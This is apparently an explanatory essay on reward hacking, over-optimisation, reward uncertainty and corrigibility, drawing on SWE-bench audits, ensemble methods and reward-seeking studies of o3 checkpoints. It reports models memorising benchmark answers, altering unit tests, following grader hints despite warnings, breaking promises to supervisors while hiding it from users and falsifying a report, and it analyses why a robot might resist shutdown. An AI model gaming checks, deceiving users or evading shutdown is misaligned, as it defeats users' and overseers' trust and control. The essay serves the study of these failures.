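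OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) mainly found that the benchmark's tests reject correct patches. The audit covered 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Reviewers found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these. One problem's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentions, so a working patch that uses another name fails. Another problem describes only one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. A patch that fails faulty tests may still be bad, and METR's maintainers rarely found a wrongly rejected one.

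A test that requires something the task doesn't mention can reject correct work, and its passes are also unreliable if a model can pass another way, such as by remembering the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning included the detail that the Django software project had introduced it around version 4.1. An ordinary correct patch would fail that test, so a pass is strong evidence that the model had seen the answer.

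OpenAI's July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro began with an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 broken, and a panel of five engineers per task judged 249 broken. Some task descriptions were vague or pointed to the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asked for one space where the hidden test expected two.

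The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little. The agents named this as the problem in 4.1% of the benchmark, while the engineers chose it as the most common issue in 9.4%. One reason may be that a wrongful pass looks like success until someone inspects the code, whereas a wrongful rejection leaves evidence, such as a good patch with a failed test. Both figures could be too low, because the reviews covered only tasks that the filter had flagged.

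Subtracting the engineers' 9.4% from their total of 34.1% leaves about 25% of tasks with faults that mostly make passing harder. If those faults rejected every correct patch, an honest model could score at most about 75%. The best reported pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so some faulty tasks must be passable, whether by following the project's conventions, by luck or by other means. The Decoder reports that some models had copied the fix from the project's commit history.

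The two errors also affect training differently. If a test rejects every patch the policy writes, every patch gets the same zero reward, so the policy learns nothing from that task. If one patch in a thousand happens to use the hidden function name, training reinforces the name, which has nothing to do with fixing the bug. Wrongful passes are more dangerous because they reward the policy from the start, which is how the exploit in the earlier pass-or-fail example spread.

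### Recognising the edge in time

None of the scores used in training showed that anything was wrong in these experiments. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the proxy scores kept rising past the peak. In Liu and colleagues' runs, most scores reached 9 out of 9, after which they could no longer be used to tell policies apart.

Developers who can occasionally measure V may be able to use the fitted curves to estimate where the gold score will peak before they reach that point. For best-of-n, dividing the gold score by d gives α − βd, a straight line that starts at α and has fallen to α/2 at the peak. A developer could therefore measure V at a few small values of n, draw the line, and extend it to α/2. For reinforcement learning, the same ratio plotted against log d is a line of slope −β, and the peak comes when the ratio has fallen to β. This method works only if the line stays straight, as it did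 in the best-of-n test up to 60,000 samples. The curves also describe averages over many prompts. In Ye and Benton's runs, the point where over-optimisation began could vary greatly from run to run, so one run's peak is a poor guide to when to stop the next.

Ye and Benton also tracked the correlation between proxy and expert scores on the policy's current outputs. If each training step changed the probability of every output separately, in proportion to how far its proxy score was above or below average, expert scores would rise whenever the two scores were positively correlated. The correlation fell during training, and fell faster for proxies that were easier to over-optimise. Expert scores sometimes fell even while the correlation was still positive, possibly because changing a model's weights also affects outputs that weren't sampled.

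Estimating the correlation cleanly took about 1,000 expert judgements. In the experiments with prompted proxies, the direct check used only 100 judgements after every 50 steps of training, so 1,000 would be enough for about ten checks. The developer saves a copy of the policy at each check and stops training when the expert's marks fall significantly. This detects the edge of the proxy's range shortly after the policy has crossed it, which is soon enough if she can return to an earlier copy. This method would have prevented the damage that Wolf and colleagues couldn't undo with better proxies.

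The direct check would have missed the failure that Liu and colleagues found, because the gold judge's scores never fell. The one visible sign was that these scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, whereas the curves of Gao and colleagues flatten as optimisation continues. A sudden improvement late in training is a good reason to read some outputs, though it could be real. Reading a few would have revealed the failure in this case, because the policy had refused to write the essay the user asked for.

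## Acting on uncertainty about the reward: caution and questions

Reading outputs and stopping in time both rely on people to notice that a score has gone wrong. A developer can also give the system several candidates for the intended value, each with a probability, and have it consider them all when it acts. The robots in Lavaland did this with the posterior from inverse reward design. But the posterior alone doesn't determine how to act, and a system that follows the usual rule of maximizing expected reward acts as it would if it were certain of the average reward.

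### Maximising the mean

The usual rule is to maximise expected value. If candidate $V_i$ has probability $p_i$, the expected value of a policy π is

$$\sum_i p_i\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[V_i] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_i p_i V_i\Big].$$

The right-hand side contains a single reward function, the posterior mean. A system that follows this rule therefore behaves exactly as if it were certain that the mean was the right reward. If two outputs have the same mean reward, the rule ranks them equally, even if one is well understood and the other could be excellent or terrible.

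In the earlier lava example, crossing is worth 3 if lava is harmless and −7 if it is harmful. A robot that puts the probability of harm at 20% calculates a mean of 1.0 for crossing, so it crosses, as it would at any probability below 30%. The robots in Lavaland stayed off the lava because they planned for the worst case.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, defends maximising the mean across possible goals in his post *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019). An agent that is unsure which of several goals is right may do best by pursuing the most likely one and neglecting the rest, although this looks like a typical case of Goodhart's law. This depends on how value grows with the effort spent on each goal. Suppose a system has ten hours to spend, and is 60% sure that its users want bugs fixed and 40% sure that they want documentation. If each hour spent on the right goal adds one unit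 of value, ten hours on bugs have an expected value of 6, and an even split has only 5. If value instead grows with the square root of the hours, the system maximises the mean by hedging. About seven hours on bugs and three on documentation then have an expected value of 2.28, compared with 1.90 for ten hours on bugs.

Armstrong argues that people who fear the first kind of behaviour usually know something that the agent's beliefs leave out. They may know that most human goals have diminishing returns, or that the true goal is one the agent considers unlikely. If they put that knowledge into the prior, the mean will reflect it, and the agent won't need a separate rule of caution.

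This defence depends on an accurate posterior. If the robot puts the probability of harmful lava at 20% when it should be 40%, it expects to gain 1.0 by crossing, but on average it will lose 1.0. Errors of this size are easy to make about terrain that nobody has examined, and a wide search tends to find them.

### Planning for the worst case

Worst-case planning chooses the policy whose lowest value under any candidate reward is as high as possible. It requires a list of candidates but not their probabilities, so it would keep the robot off the lava whether the probability is 20% or 40%. In practice the probabilities still matter, because the system usually draws its list from the posterior. A candidate with a probability of 1% is missing from 37% of samples of size 100, and a plan made from one of those samples offers no protection against it.

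A less obvious problem is that the worst case depends on the zero point of each candidate reward function. Adding a constant to a candidate's value for every path doesn't change how it ranks the paths. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that such shifts also leave the posterior unchanged, and the shifts don't affect which path has the highest mean. But they can change which path has the best worst case, because finding the worst case requires comparing values across candidates.

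| Zero point for each candidate | Worst case of crossing | Worst case of going round | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going round | −7 | 0 | Go round |
| Crossing | 0 | −3 | Cross |
| The best path under that candidate | −7 | −3 | Go round |

The path used as the zero point always has a value of 0, which makes it look safe. The designer therefore has to choose a zero point she has good reason to think acceptable, such as behaviour she has already watched. The last row measures each path by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best value possible under the candidate. This favours neither path in advance.

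The same issue arises with reward models trained on comparisons, since their scores have no natural zero. Before taking the lowest of several models' scores, a developer has to align the scores, for instance by subtracting from each model's score its average for the reference policy's answers to the same prompt.

### Between the mean and the minimum

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a rule that has both the mean and the worst case as limits. For a given output, let p(r) be the distribution of rewards that the developer considers possible. An imaginary opponent may replace p with any other distribution Q, but pays β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The *effective reward* is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

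$$\tilde r = \min_Q \left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\right\}.$$

To solve this, let $Q^*(r) = p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/Z$, where $Z = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This distribution shifts weight towards low rewards. Taking logarithms gives $r = -\beta\log(Q^*/p) - \beta\log Z$. If we substitute this for r, the expression in braces becomes

$$\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,Q^*) - \beta\log Z.$$

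The first term is zero when Q = Q* and positive otherwise, so the minimum is

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right].$$

When β is very large, the opponent can't afford to move away from p, and the effective reward is the mean. As β approaches zero, moving costs nothing, and the opponent puts all the weight on the lowest possible reward. In between, the effective reward has the expansion

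$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \dots,$$

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of p, and κ₃, its third central moment, measures skew. For a normal distribution every term after the second is zero, which leaves the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Developers had already been using the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty to combine the scores of several reward models. The derivation shows what each rule assumes about the distribution and about the strength of the opponent.

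To adapt an illustration from the paper, suppose eight of ten reward models give a suspicious output a score of 1 and the other two give it −3, while all ten give a plain output 0.1. The suspicious output has the higher mean score, 0.2 compared with 0.1. The plain output's effective reward is 0.1 at every β because the models agree about it. The table shows the suspicious output's effective reward.

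| β | Effective reward | Variance formula |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 1 | −1.46 | −1.08 |
| 0.25 | −2.60 | −4.92 |

At β = 20 the suspicious output still scores slightly higher than the plain one, but below about β = 13.5 the plain one scores higher. At β = 1 the opponent raises the weight on the two dissenting models from 20% to 93%. The variance formula is too lenient here because it ignores the skew towards low scores. At β = 0.25 it gives −4.92, which is lower than any weighted average of the ten scores could be, since no model scored the output below −3.

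Hahami and colleagues also derive a Bayesian version with the opposite effect. They treat $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that an output is "optimal" and average it over the possible rewards, which gives an effective reward of $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$. This is never below the mean. At β = 1 it raises the suspicious output to 0.78, because a chance of a high reward adds more to the average than an equal chance of a low one takes away. The caution in their other derivation therefore comes entirely from the imaginary opponent, since neither uncertainty nor Bayes' rule implies caution.

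They set β equal to the weight of the KL penalty in training, so there is no extra number to tune. This is a convention, since, as they acknowledge, the two numbers serve different purposes and need not be equal. One sensible result is that a developer who weakens the KL penalty to optimise harder also gets more caution.

A small ensemble gives a poor estimate of p. With five models and normally distributed scores, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71%, and estimates of skew are worse. The paper, which is purely theoretical, therefore recommends the variance formula as a default, despite its behaviour at small β. Estimates from the exact formula tend to be too high because a small ensemble often has no model that gives the rare low score.

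### What ensembles catch and what they miss

The main experiments on combining reward models are in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), which repeated the gold-model experiment of Gao and colleagues with a quarter of the training labels wrong. In best-of-n sampling, using the lowest score in the ensemble, or the mean score minus a penalty for variance, almost eliminated over-optimisation and improved the gold score by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, these rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

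In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found that reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data often disagreed once optimisation had changed the policy's outputs. Ensembles are useful because of this disagreement. Ensembles of separately pretrained models did better than ensembles whose members differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, and both did better than single models. But neither kind eliminated reward hacking, because sometimes every member had the same bias, such as a preference for answers formatted as lists, and the optimised policy exploited it.

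An ensemble can reveal errors caused by random variation in training. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models' scores for a single answer about the creators of Superman varied widely. In a simulated choice among three options, a policy optimised on noisy estimates had a 39% chance of doing worse than choosing at random. When the policy moved less towards options with noisier estimates, the chance fell to 0.15%.

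That simulation assumes the errors average zero and are independent across outputs. Some of the paper's experiments with language models build in a similar assumption. In these, another language model gives each answer a range of scores. The width of the range is used as the uncertainty and its midpoint as the true reward, so the errors are centred on the truth by construction.

An error that all models in the ensemble share causes no disagreement among them. If all ten models gave a worthless output a score of 2, its effective reward would be 2 at every β, and it would beat both outputs in the earlier example.

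Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, explicitly assumes that the expected error in the reward is no larger than some function that increases with disagreement among models and among human annotators. Methods of this kind usually leave this assumption implicit. It is false when errors are shared, and models trained on the same comparisons from the same base model can agree for many reasons other than being right.

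### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) detect unusual outputs without a second reward model. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers from the policy, and the network does this poorly on unusual answers. They subtract a multiple of the network's error from the reward score and choose the best of n answers by the result. This can catch an output that every model in an ensemble would overrate, as long as the output looks unusual.

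They tested the method with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on three sets of problems, after training the small network only on answers to school maths problems from the first set, GSM8K. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
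| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model's score and choosing the most familiar answer worked best. So part of the benefit may be unrelated to uncertainty about the reward, because this policy's typical answers may be right more often than its unusual ones.

Two examples from the paper are consistent with this. For one problem, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. For another problem, a short, correct and properly formatted answer rose from 976th to first. But the method would also demote a correct solution with an unusual approach, and it does nothing about errors typical of the policy.

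The small network also has to be imperfect at reproducing the reward model's features. Larger versions reproduced them with about half the error but led to worse choices, with around 80% accuracy compared with around 82%. Yu and colleagues think this is because the larger networks also reproduced the features of unfamiliar answers.

### Training against every correlated reward

Instead of collecting several reward models, a developer can define the candidates mathematically. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function that has a given correlation ρ with the proxy under the reference policy, and train the policy against the worst of them. If all rewards have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, the worst-case value of a policy π is

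$$\rho\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \mathbb{E}_\pi[U]^2}.$$

This is the simple form of the chi-squared bound with $\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]^2$ subtracted under the root. The subtraction is valid because the opponent controls only the part of V that is uncorrelated with U, so it can't exploit a change in the policy that merely follows U. With a correlation of 0.9, the guaranteed gain from best-of-10 rises from 0.48 to 0.78 standard deviations, but best-of-100 still has no guaranteed gain.

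Some cautious changes are therefore safe for every reward in the set. If a policy multiplies each output's reference probability by 1 + εU, with ε small enough that no probability becomes negative, the second root is zero, so the intended value rises by exactly ρε whichever reward is the true one.

Liu and colleagues compared worst-case training with Laidlaw and colleagues' chi-squared penalty on the same four tasks and a small grid world in which the agent waters tomatoes. Scores are in standard deviations of reward under the reference policy, which scores zero.

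| | True reward, χ² penalty | True reward, worst-case training | Worst case, χ² penalty | Worst case, worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic policy | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Chatbot | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

Worst-case training greatly improved the worst case in most tasks, but every figure in the last column is still negative. The reference policy's worst case is 0, because every candidate reward averages 0 under it. By the method's own criterion, the developer would therefore have done better not to train. The formula does not guarantee that any of these policies improves on the reference policy, and their true rewards rose only because the true reward was not the worst candidate.

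The chatbot experiment also tested an ensemble that averaged five small reward models. On the original scale of the true reward, the ensemble raised the chatbot's score from 15.97 to 16.12, compared with 16.32 for worst-case training and 16.51 for the chi-squared penalty.

The results also depend heavily on the assumed correlation, ρ. In the traffic task, Liu and colleagues tried nine values of ρ, and only 0.3 and 0.4 gave a policy with a higher true reward than the reference policy. They chose 0.3 based on the worst-case score, which a developer can estimate without the true reward. They say there is no principled way to choose ρ yet. A developer who can measure the true reward on a sample can estimate ρ with a confidence interval and use the lower end.

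The true-reward columns show that caution can lower reward. In three of the five tasks, worst-case training earned less than the chi-squared penalty because it gave up some reward to guard against candidates that turned out to be wrong. In the earlier example, choosing the plain output would lose 0.9 if the eight approving reward models were right. Taking the minimum also lowers an output's score more as the ensemble grows. If the models' scores for an output are independent draws from a normal distribution, the lowest of ten averages 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 100 averages 2.51 below.

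### Asking before acting

A system that can ask a person doesn't have to accept this loss. Suppose the person can tell whether the suspicious output is worth 1 or −3, and the system thinks there is an 80% chance that it is worth 1. If the system asks, it can use the suspicious output when it is worth 1 and the plain one otherwise, for an expected value of 0.82. Without asking, the suspicious output is worth 0.2 on average and the plain one 0.1. Even a system that only maximises the mean should therefore ask if doing so loses less than 0.62. The equality at the start of this section assumed that the system learns nothing more before it acts. If it can learn more, its uncertainty affects what it should do.

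*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this reasoning to shutting a robot down. The robot can take an action of uncertain value V, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for a person to either let it proceed or switch it off. If the person knows V and lets the robot proceed only when V is positive, waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(V, 0)]$. This is at least as much as either alternative is worth, and strictly more if the robot thinks V could be either positive or negative.

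If there is a 20% chance that lava is harmful, crossing at once is worth 1.0 and waiting is worth 2.4. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working, because a person's use of the switch is evidence that the action is bad. If the robot knew whether crossing was good or bad, it would gain nothing by waiting.

The argument weakens when people make mistakes. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability q. At a 20% chance of harm, waiting is still better if q is below 37%, but at a 1% chance, q has to be below 2.3%. As the robot becomes more confident, it has less reason to defer to a fallible person.

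Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) show in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that when people give imperfect orders, a robot that infers what they want can do better than one that simply obeys. They still suggest erring on the side of obedience, because the robot may have a wrong model of what people care about or how rational they are.

### When there is nothing left to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky raises a deeper objection in the Arbital article *Problem of fully updated deference*. In the off-switch game, the robot defers because it expects to learn something from the person's decision. Once it expects to learn nothing more from people, it no longer has this reason to defer.

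The robot can reach that point while still uncertain. Suppose it puts the chance of harmful lava at 20% and thinks nobody else knows any better. Crossing is worth 1.0 on average and a shutdown is worth 0, so the robot has a reason to cross and to stop anyone from switching it off. Its remaining uncertainty makes no difference because, as at the start, it compares only average values. Even before that point, a robot that can get the information another way, such as by studying people's past decisions, has no need to let them control it.

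The lapse is most dangerous when the robot has learned the wrong goal. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) examines robots that learn a person's goal through interaction, and gives examples where a programmer's mistake in the set of possible rewards removes the robot's incentive to follow a shutdown command. If the set leaves out something people care about, the robot may treat their objections as mistakes.

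People want an off switch mainly for the case where the robot's posterior is wrong. A defender of the off-switch argument can correctly reply that a robot with an accurate posterior is right to stop deferring, because it has already taken into account everything the person knows, but this doesn't help much when the posterior is wrong.

Another reply is that a robot should keep learning preferences while it is in use, because people's wishes change and new situations arise. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) compares systems that do this with systems that first learn a reward and then optimise it. A kitchen robot that keeps learning can make the dough for a pie while it waits to find out which filling someone wants. It can also save its questions for when the answers matter.

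*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) shows that the approach can work on a larger problem. Its assistant helps people build structures in Minecraft without knowing the design in advance. It infers what they want from what they do, and people needed fewer actions to finish with its help.

A robot that is still learning has reason to defer only while the information it would gain is worth the wait. If it puts the chance that lava is harmful at 1%, a perfect answer is worth only 0.07 steps. If waiting sets it back by more than that, it will go ahead, so it can stop deferring long before it has learned everything.

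Caution can give a robot a reason to accept a shutdown that doesn't depend on learning. With a 20% chance of harm and β = 1, the effective reward of crossing is −5.4, so a robot that used this formula would accept a shutdown even if it expected to learn nothing. This works only if a shutdown is acceptable under every candidate reward. For a car on a motorway, switching off might have the worst outcome. The robot would also accept shutdowns, and refuse to cross, in the many cases where lava was harmless.

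Designers could instead give the robot a separate rule to obey shutdown commands, whatever it believes about the reward. The robot would then obey even a command that gave it no new information. But if the robot otherwise maximises expected reward, it still has an incentive to keep people from giving the command, for example by hiding information that would alarm them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues discuss this problem in *Corrigibility* (2015), and none of the designs they consider fully solves it.

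## Whether trained models pursue the intention or the grader's verdict

Unlike a robot that plans from a list of candidate rewards, a language model has no explicit list of goals. Training adjusts its weights until its outputs score well, and the developer has to find out afterwards what the model is trying to do, if anything.

Suppose the coding model has trained for months on good tests. It may write working code because that is what users ask for. It may have learned that some process scores its patches, and write whatever it predicts that process will reward. Or it may have neither aim, only many habits that happened to raise its score.

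Alex Turner argued for something close to the last possibility in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In his account, reward strengthens the computations in a network that led to the rewarded action. A robot that gets reward for picking up trash becomes better at recognising trash, seeking it and putting it away. It does not have to learn that reward is good, or represent reward at all. Turner concluded that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value their reward signal intrinsically and above other things.

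The mechanism allows more outcomes than the conclusion suggests. Language models learn about tests, graders and reinforcement learning from text before their training with rewards begins. If reasoning about the grader raises a model's score, reward will strengthen that reasoning too.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), distinguishes this from reward hacking. A model that marks every difficult test as "skip" may do so from habit, without considering a grader, while a reward-seeker has no need to hack if the tests are sound.

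| Situation | Pursues the intention | Pursues the grader's verdict | Has habits that scored well |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests are sound | Working code | Working code | Working code |
| The model knows of an exploit | Working code | The exploit | Whichever it practised |
| The model learns that the grader prefers single quotes and the user double | Double quotes | Single quotes | No change |

All three models get the same score on sound tests, and further training on those tests favours none of them. An experimenter needs a case like those in the lower rows to tell the models apart.

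### Reward hints in the prompt

The easiest way to make the grader's verdict differ from the intention is to write the grader's preference into the prompt. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes an experiment in which the prompt requests a number of a given parity but includes metadata suggesting that the opposite parity earns reward. The experiment tested the released o3 and two checkpoints, one early and one late, from a reinforcement learning run in which OpenAI trained o3 for capabilities, without safety training. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one or the released model.

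A strange block of metadata in a short prompt may look like something the model is supposed to use, so the experimenters varied the field's name. Over training, the model increasingly exploited the hint when the field was called "score" or "grade", but it did not do so when the field had a name such as "cost" or "loss". The experimenters also encoded the hint in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language, and the late checkpoint decoded it by reasoning alone and then followed it.

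Telling the model not to follow the hint helped less than one would hope. The late checkpoint still followed it some of the time when the prompt called following the hint misaligned and said emphatically that nobody wanted this. It still sometimes followed the hint when warned that a person would read the reasoning behind any violation. In some of these cases, the model reasoned that the warning was probably a bluff.

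Commenters under the post disagree about what kind of reward-seeking this is. One argues that a model with a hidden long-term goal would not reveal itself over a trivial number, so a model that does so probably just wants reward in the current episode. The reply is that this checkpoint had received no safety training, so it had little reason to think that misbehaviour would have bad consequences for it. Its reasoning was also so convoluted that almost any motive would fit. Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers both kinds, because a model that wants approval for itself and one that wants it to protect another goal behave the same way while someone is grading.

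Another weakness of using prompts to measure reward-seeking is that a capable model may recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which a model sides with the user because it thinks graders will reward that choice. In another, a model calls the stated grader preference a trap and follows OpenAI's leadership. Both models would pass a test for reward-seeking, even though at least the first chose its answer to get reward.

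Reading the model's reasoning doesn't solve this problem. On evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, two checkpoints from the o3 run reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model aimed its actions at the grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues also cite a result from Anthropic, which monitored the internal activations of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Awareness doesn't imply reward-seeking, since a model can notice a grader and ignore it.

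### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues change what the model believes before the test begins, so that the prompt contains nothing suspicious. They fine-tune the model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks, written as if an invented fact were true. The documents describe what a grader rewards but never show an AI system responding to it, because the model might imitate the response.

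Early experiments instilled one party's preference at a time, and this failed. One model was trained to please OpenAI's leadership and then given documents in which EU law favoured list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python. The model concluded that leadership must endorse EU law and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learns only what the grader likes could infer that users like the same things, and would then look like a reward-seeker while trying to serve users.

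The final method therefore instils two conflicting preferences and makes two copies of the model. In one copy, the grader G prefers a feature f and another party D prefers its opposite. In the other copy they swap. If R is the rate at which each copy's code shows the feature, the *grader gap* is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

The gap ranges from −100 percentage points, for a model that always follows the other party, to 100, for one that always follows the grader. For most comparisons, the team first converts each rate to log-odds so that features with very high or very low starting rates don't distort the average.

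Suppose that, in log-odds, the grader's preference moves the model's behaviour by g and the other party's moves it by d. The two pull in opposite directions, so the copies end up at g − d and d − g from the starting point, and the gap between them is 2(g − d). The gap measures only how much more the grader's preference moves the behaviour than the other party's does. A gap of zero could come from a model that weighs both parties equally, or from one whose behaviour doesn't respond to either.

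The experiments used three coding style choices unrelated to quality: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotes, and two ways of handling errors. The parties were the grader, users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, invented EU regulations. There were about 4,600 documents, or roughly 10 million tokens, for each party's position.

To check the method, the team trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, users and leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps always favoured the party the model was trained to please. For the grader-pleasing model, the gap between grader and user on comprehensions was 81 points. But on three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and the extra training moved it towards users. The method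 therefore detected the change even where it identified the wrong party, which makes it more reliable for comparing two versions of a model than for determining which party a single model serves.

### What happened to o3 during training

The main experiment compares versions. OpenAI supplied four checkpoints from the o3 capabilities run. The team fine-tuned 36 copies of each, one for every combination of a pair of parties, a style and a direction, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

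Averaged over all tasks, the grader rose relative to users, leadership and EU law between the early and late checkpoints, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on short Python tasks and much less clear on some others. In one set that mixed coding with ethical dilemmas, the estimated probability that the grader had risen relative to users was only 17%.

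By the formula above, the grader gap could also rise because all the other parties lost the same amount of influence, leaving the gaps among them flat. EU law is the most useful comparison for checking this. If an invented regulation about loops had little influence on the early checkpoint, that influence couldn't have fallen much, so most of the rise must come from the grader gaining influence.

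Quotation marks are harmless, so the next experiment tested honesty. In a task called Broken Promises, the model needs a restricted file-editing tool to finish its work. To get access, it has to promise a supervisor never to use the tool. It can then keep the promise and fail the task, or break it and finish. The table shows how often two of the checkpoints broke the promise after fine-tuning.

| What the documents said | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
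|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

Changing the documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. A model that followed leadership would have broken more promises in the lower row than in the upper, so the late checkpoint's good behaviour in the lower row went against what it had read about its developers' wishes. In one transcript from the upper row, it recalled that leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure whether or not the task gets done, reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, and broke its promise without telling the user. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model could avoid bad consequences only by falsifying a regulatory report.

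At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed the rate of broken promises well below its level before fine-tuning. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty and promises made any model more honest, whoever was supposed to prefer honesty. The late checkpoint already broke its promise most of the time before fine-tuning, and the documents about a grader that rewards finishing left that rate about the same. The experiment therefore did not turn an honest model into a dishonest one. The late checkpoint mostly stopped breaking its promise when it came to believe that honesty would be rewarded.

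This finding is still worrying because a developer who trained this checkpoint to be honest in graded tasks might get honest behaviour wherever the model expected a grader to reward it, but have no reason to expect it elsewhere.

### Models trained to cheat

The team also had two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which had trained them on coding tasks until they learned to pass by altering the unit tests. If the training had taught only that trick, a grader's preferences about list comprehensions should not have particularly affected the models' behaviour.

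In the model based on gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original. The documents never mentioned unit-test exploits, so the model seems to have learned something more general than a habit of altering tests. In a second model, based on Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. This is consistent with Redwood's separate report that this model took up reward hacking less strongly, although two models provide only weak evidence. The documents also describe OpenAI's graders and leadership, which have no obvious relevance to Kimi, a model made by another company.

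These results count against the habits account as a complete description of such models. They don't contradict Turner's narrower claim that agents won't value reward intrinsically and primarily, because the experiment measures whether beliefs about the grader change behaviour, not why. All of these tests also involved code, so a model that seeks reward in coding tasks could still act from habit in conversation.

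### Other explanations for the rising gap

The late checkpoint may simply have made better use of the documents. On ten of the task sets, among the longest chains of reasoning, it mentioned the instilled preferences about 11% of the time, compared with about 1% for the early checkpoint. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the transcripts that recalled the preferences correctly. The grader gap still rose against each of the other parties, with an estimated probability of at least 99.7%. But this filter kept no more than 1.1% of the early checkpoint's transcripts on any of those ten sets, so the comparison relies on a small and perhaps unusual set of transcripts.

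The rise also appeared between transcripts of similar length, so longer reasoning did not explain it. Raw percentages gave the same trend, so the log-odds scale did not explain it either. And all four checkpoints could identify what the grader preferred when asked directly.

The oddness of the preferences is harder to deal with. One synthetic document quotes OpenAI's chief executive calling double quotes a reflection of the company's core values. A model with a lot of experience of automated graders might well believe that a grader checks for quotation marks but doubt that a chief executive cares. The grader would then gain influence over the model because the documents about it were easier to believe. When the team asked the early and late checkpoints to rate how realistic the documents looked, the late one gave slightly lower ratings for every party, and the drop did not appear smaller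 for the grader. Højmark and colleagues call this weak evidence, since a model's rating of a document it is shown may not match how much it absorbs from that document in training.

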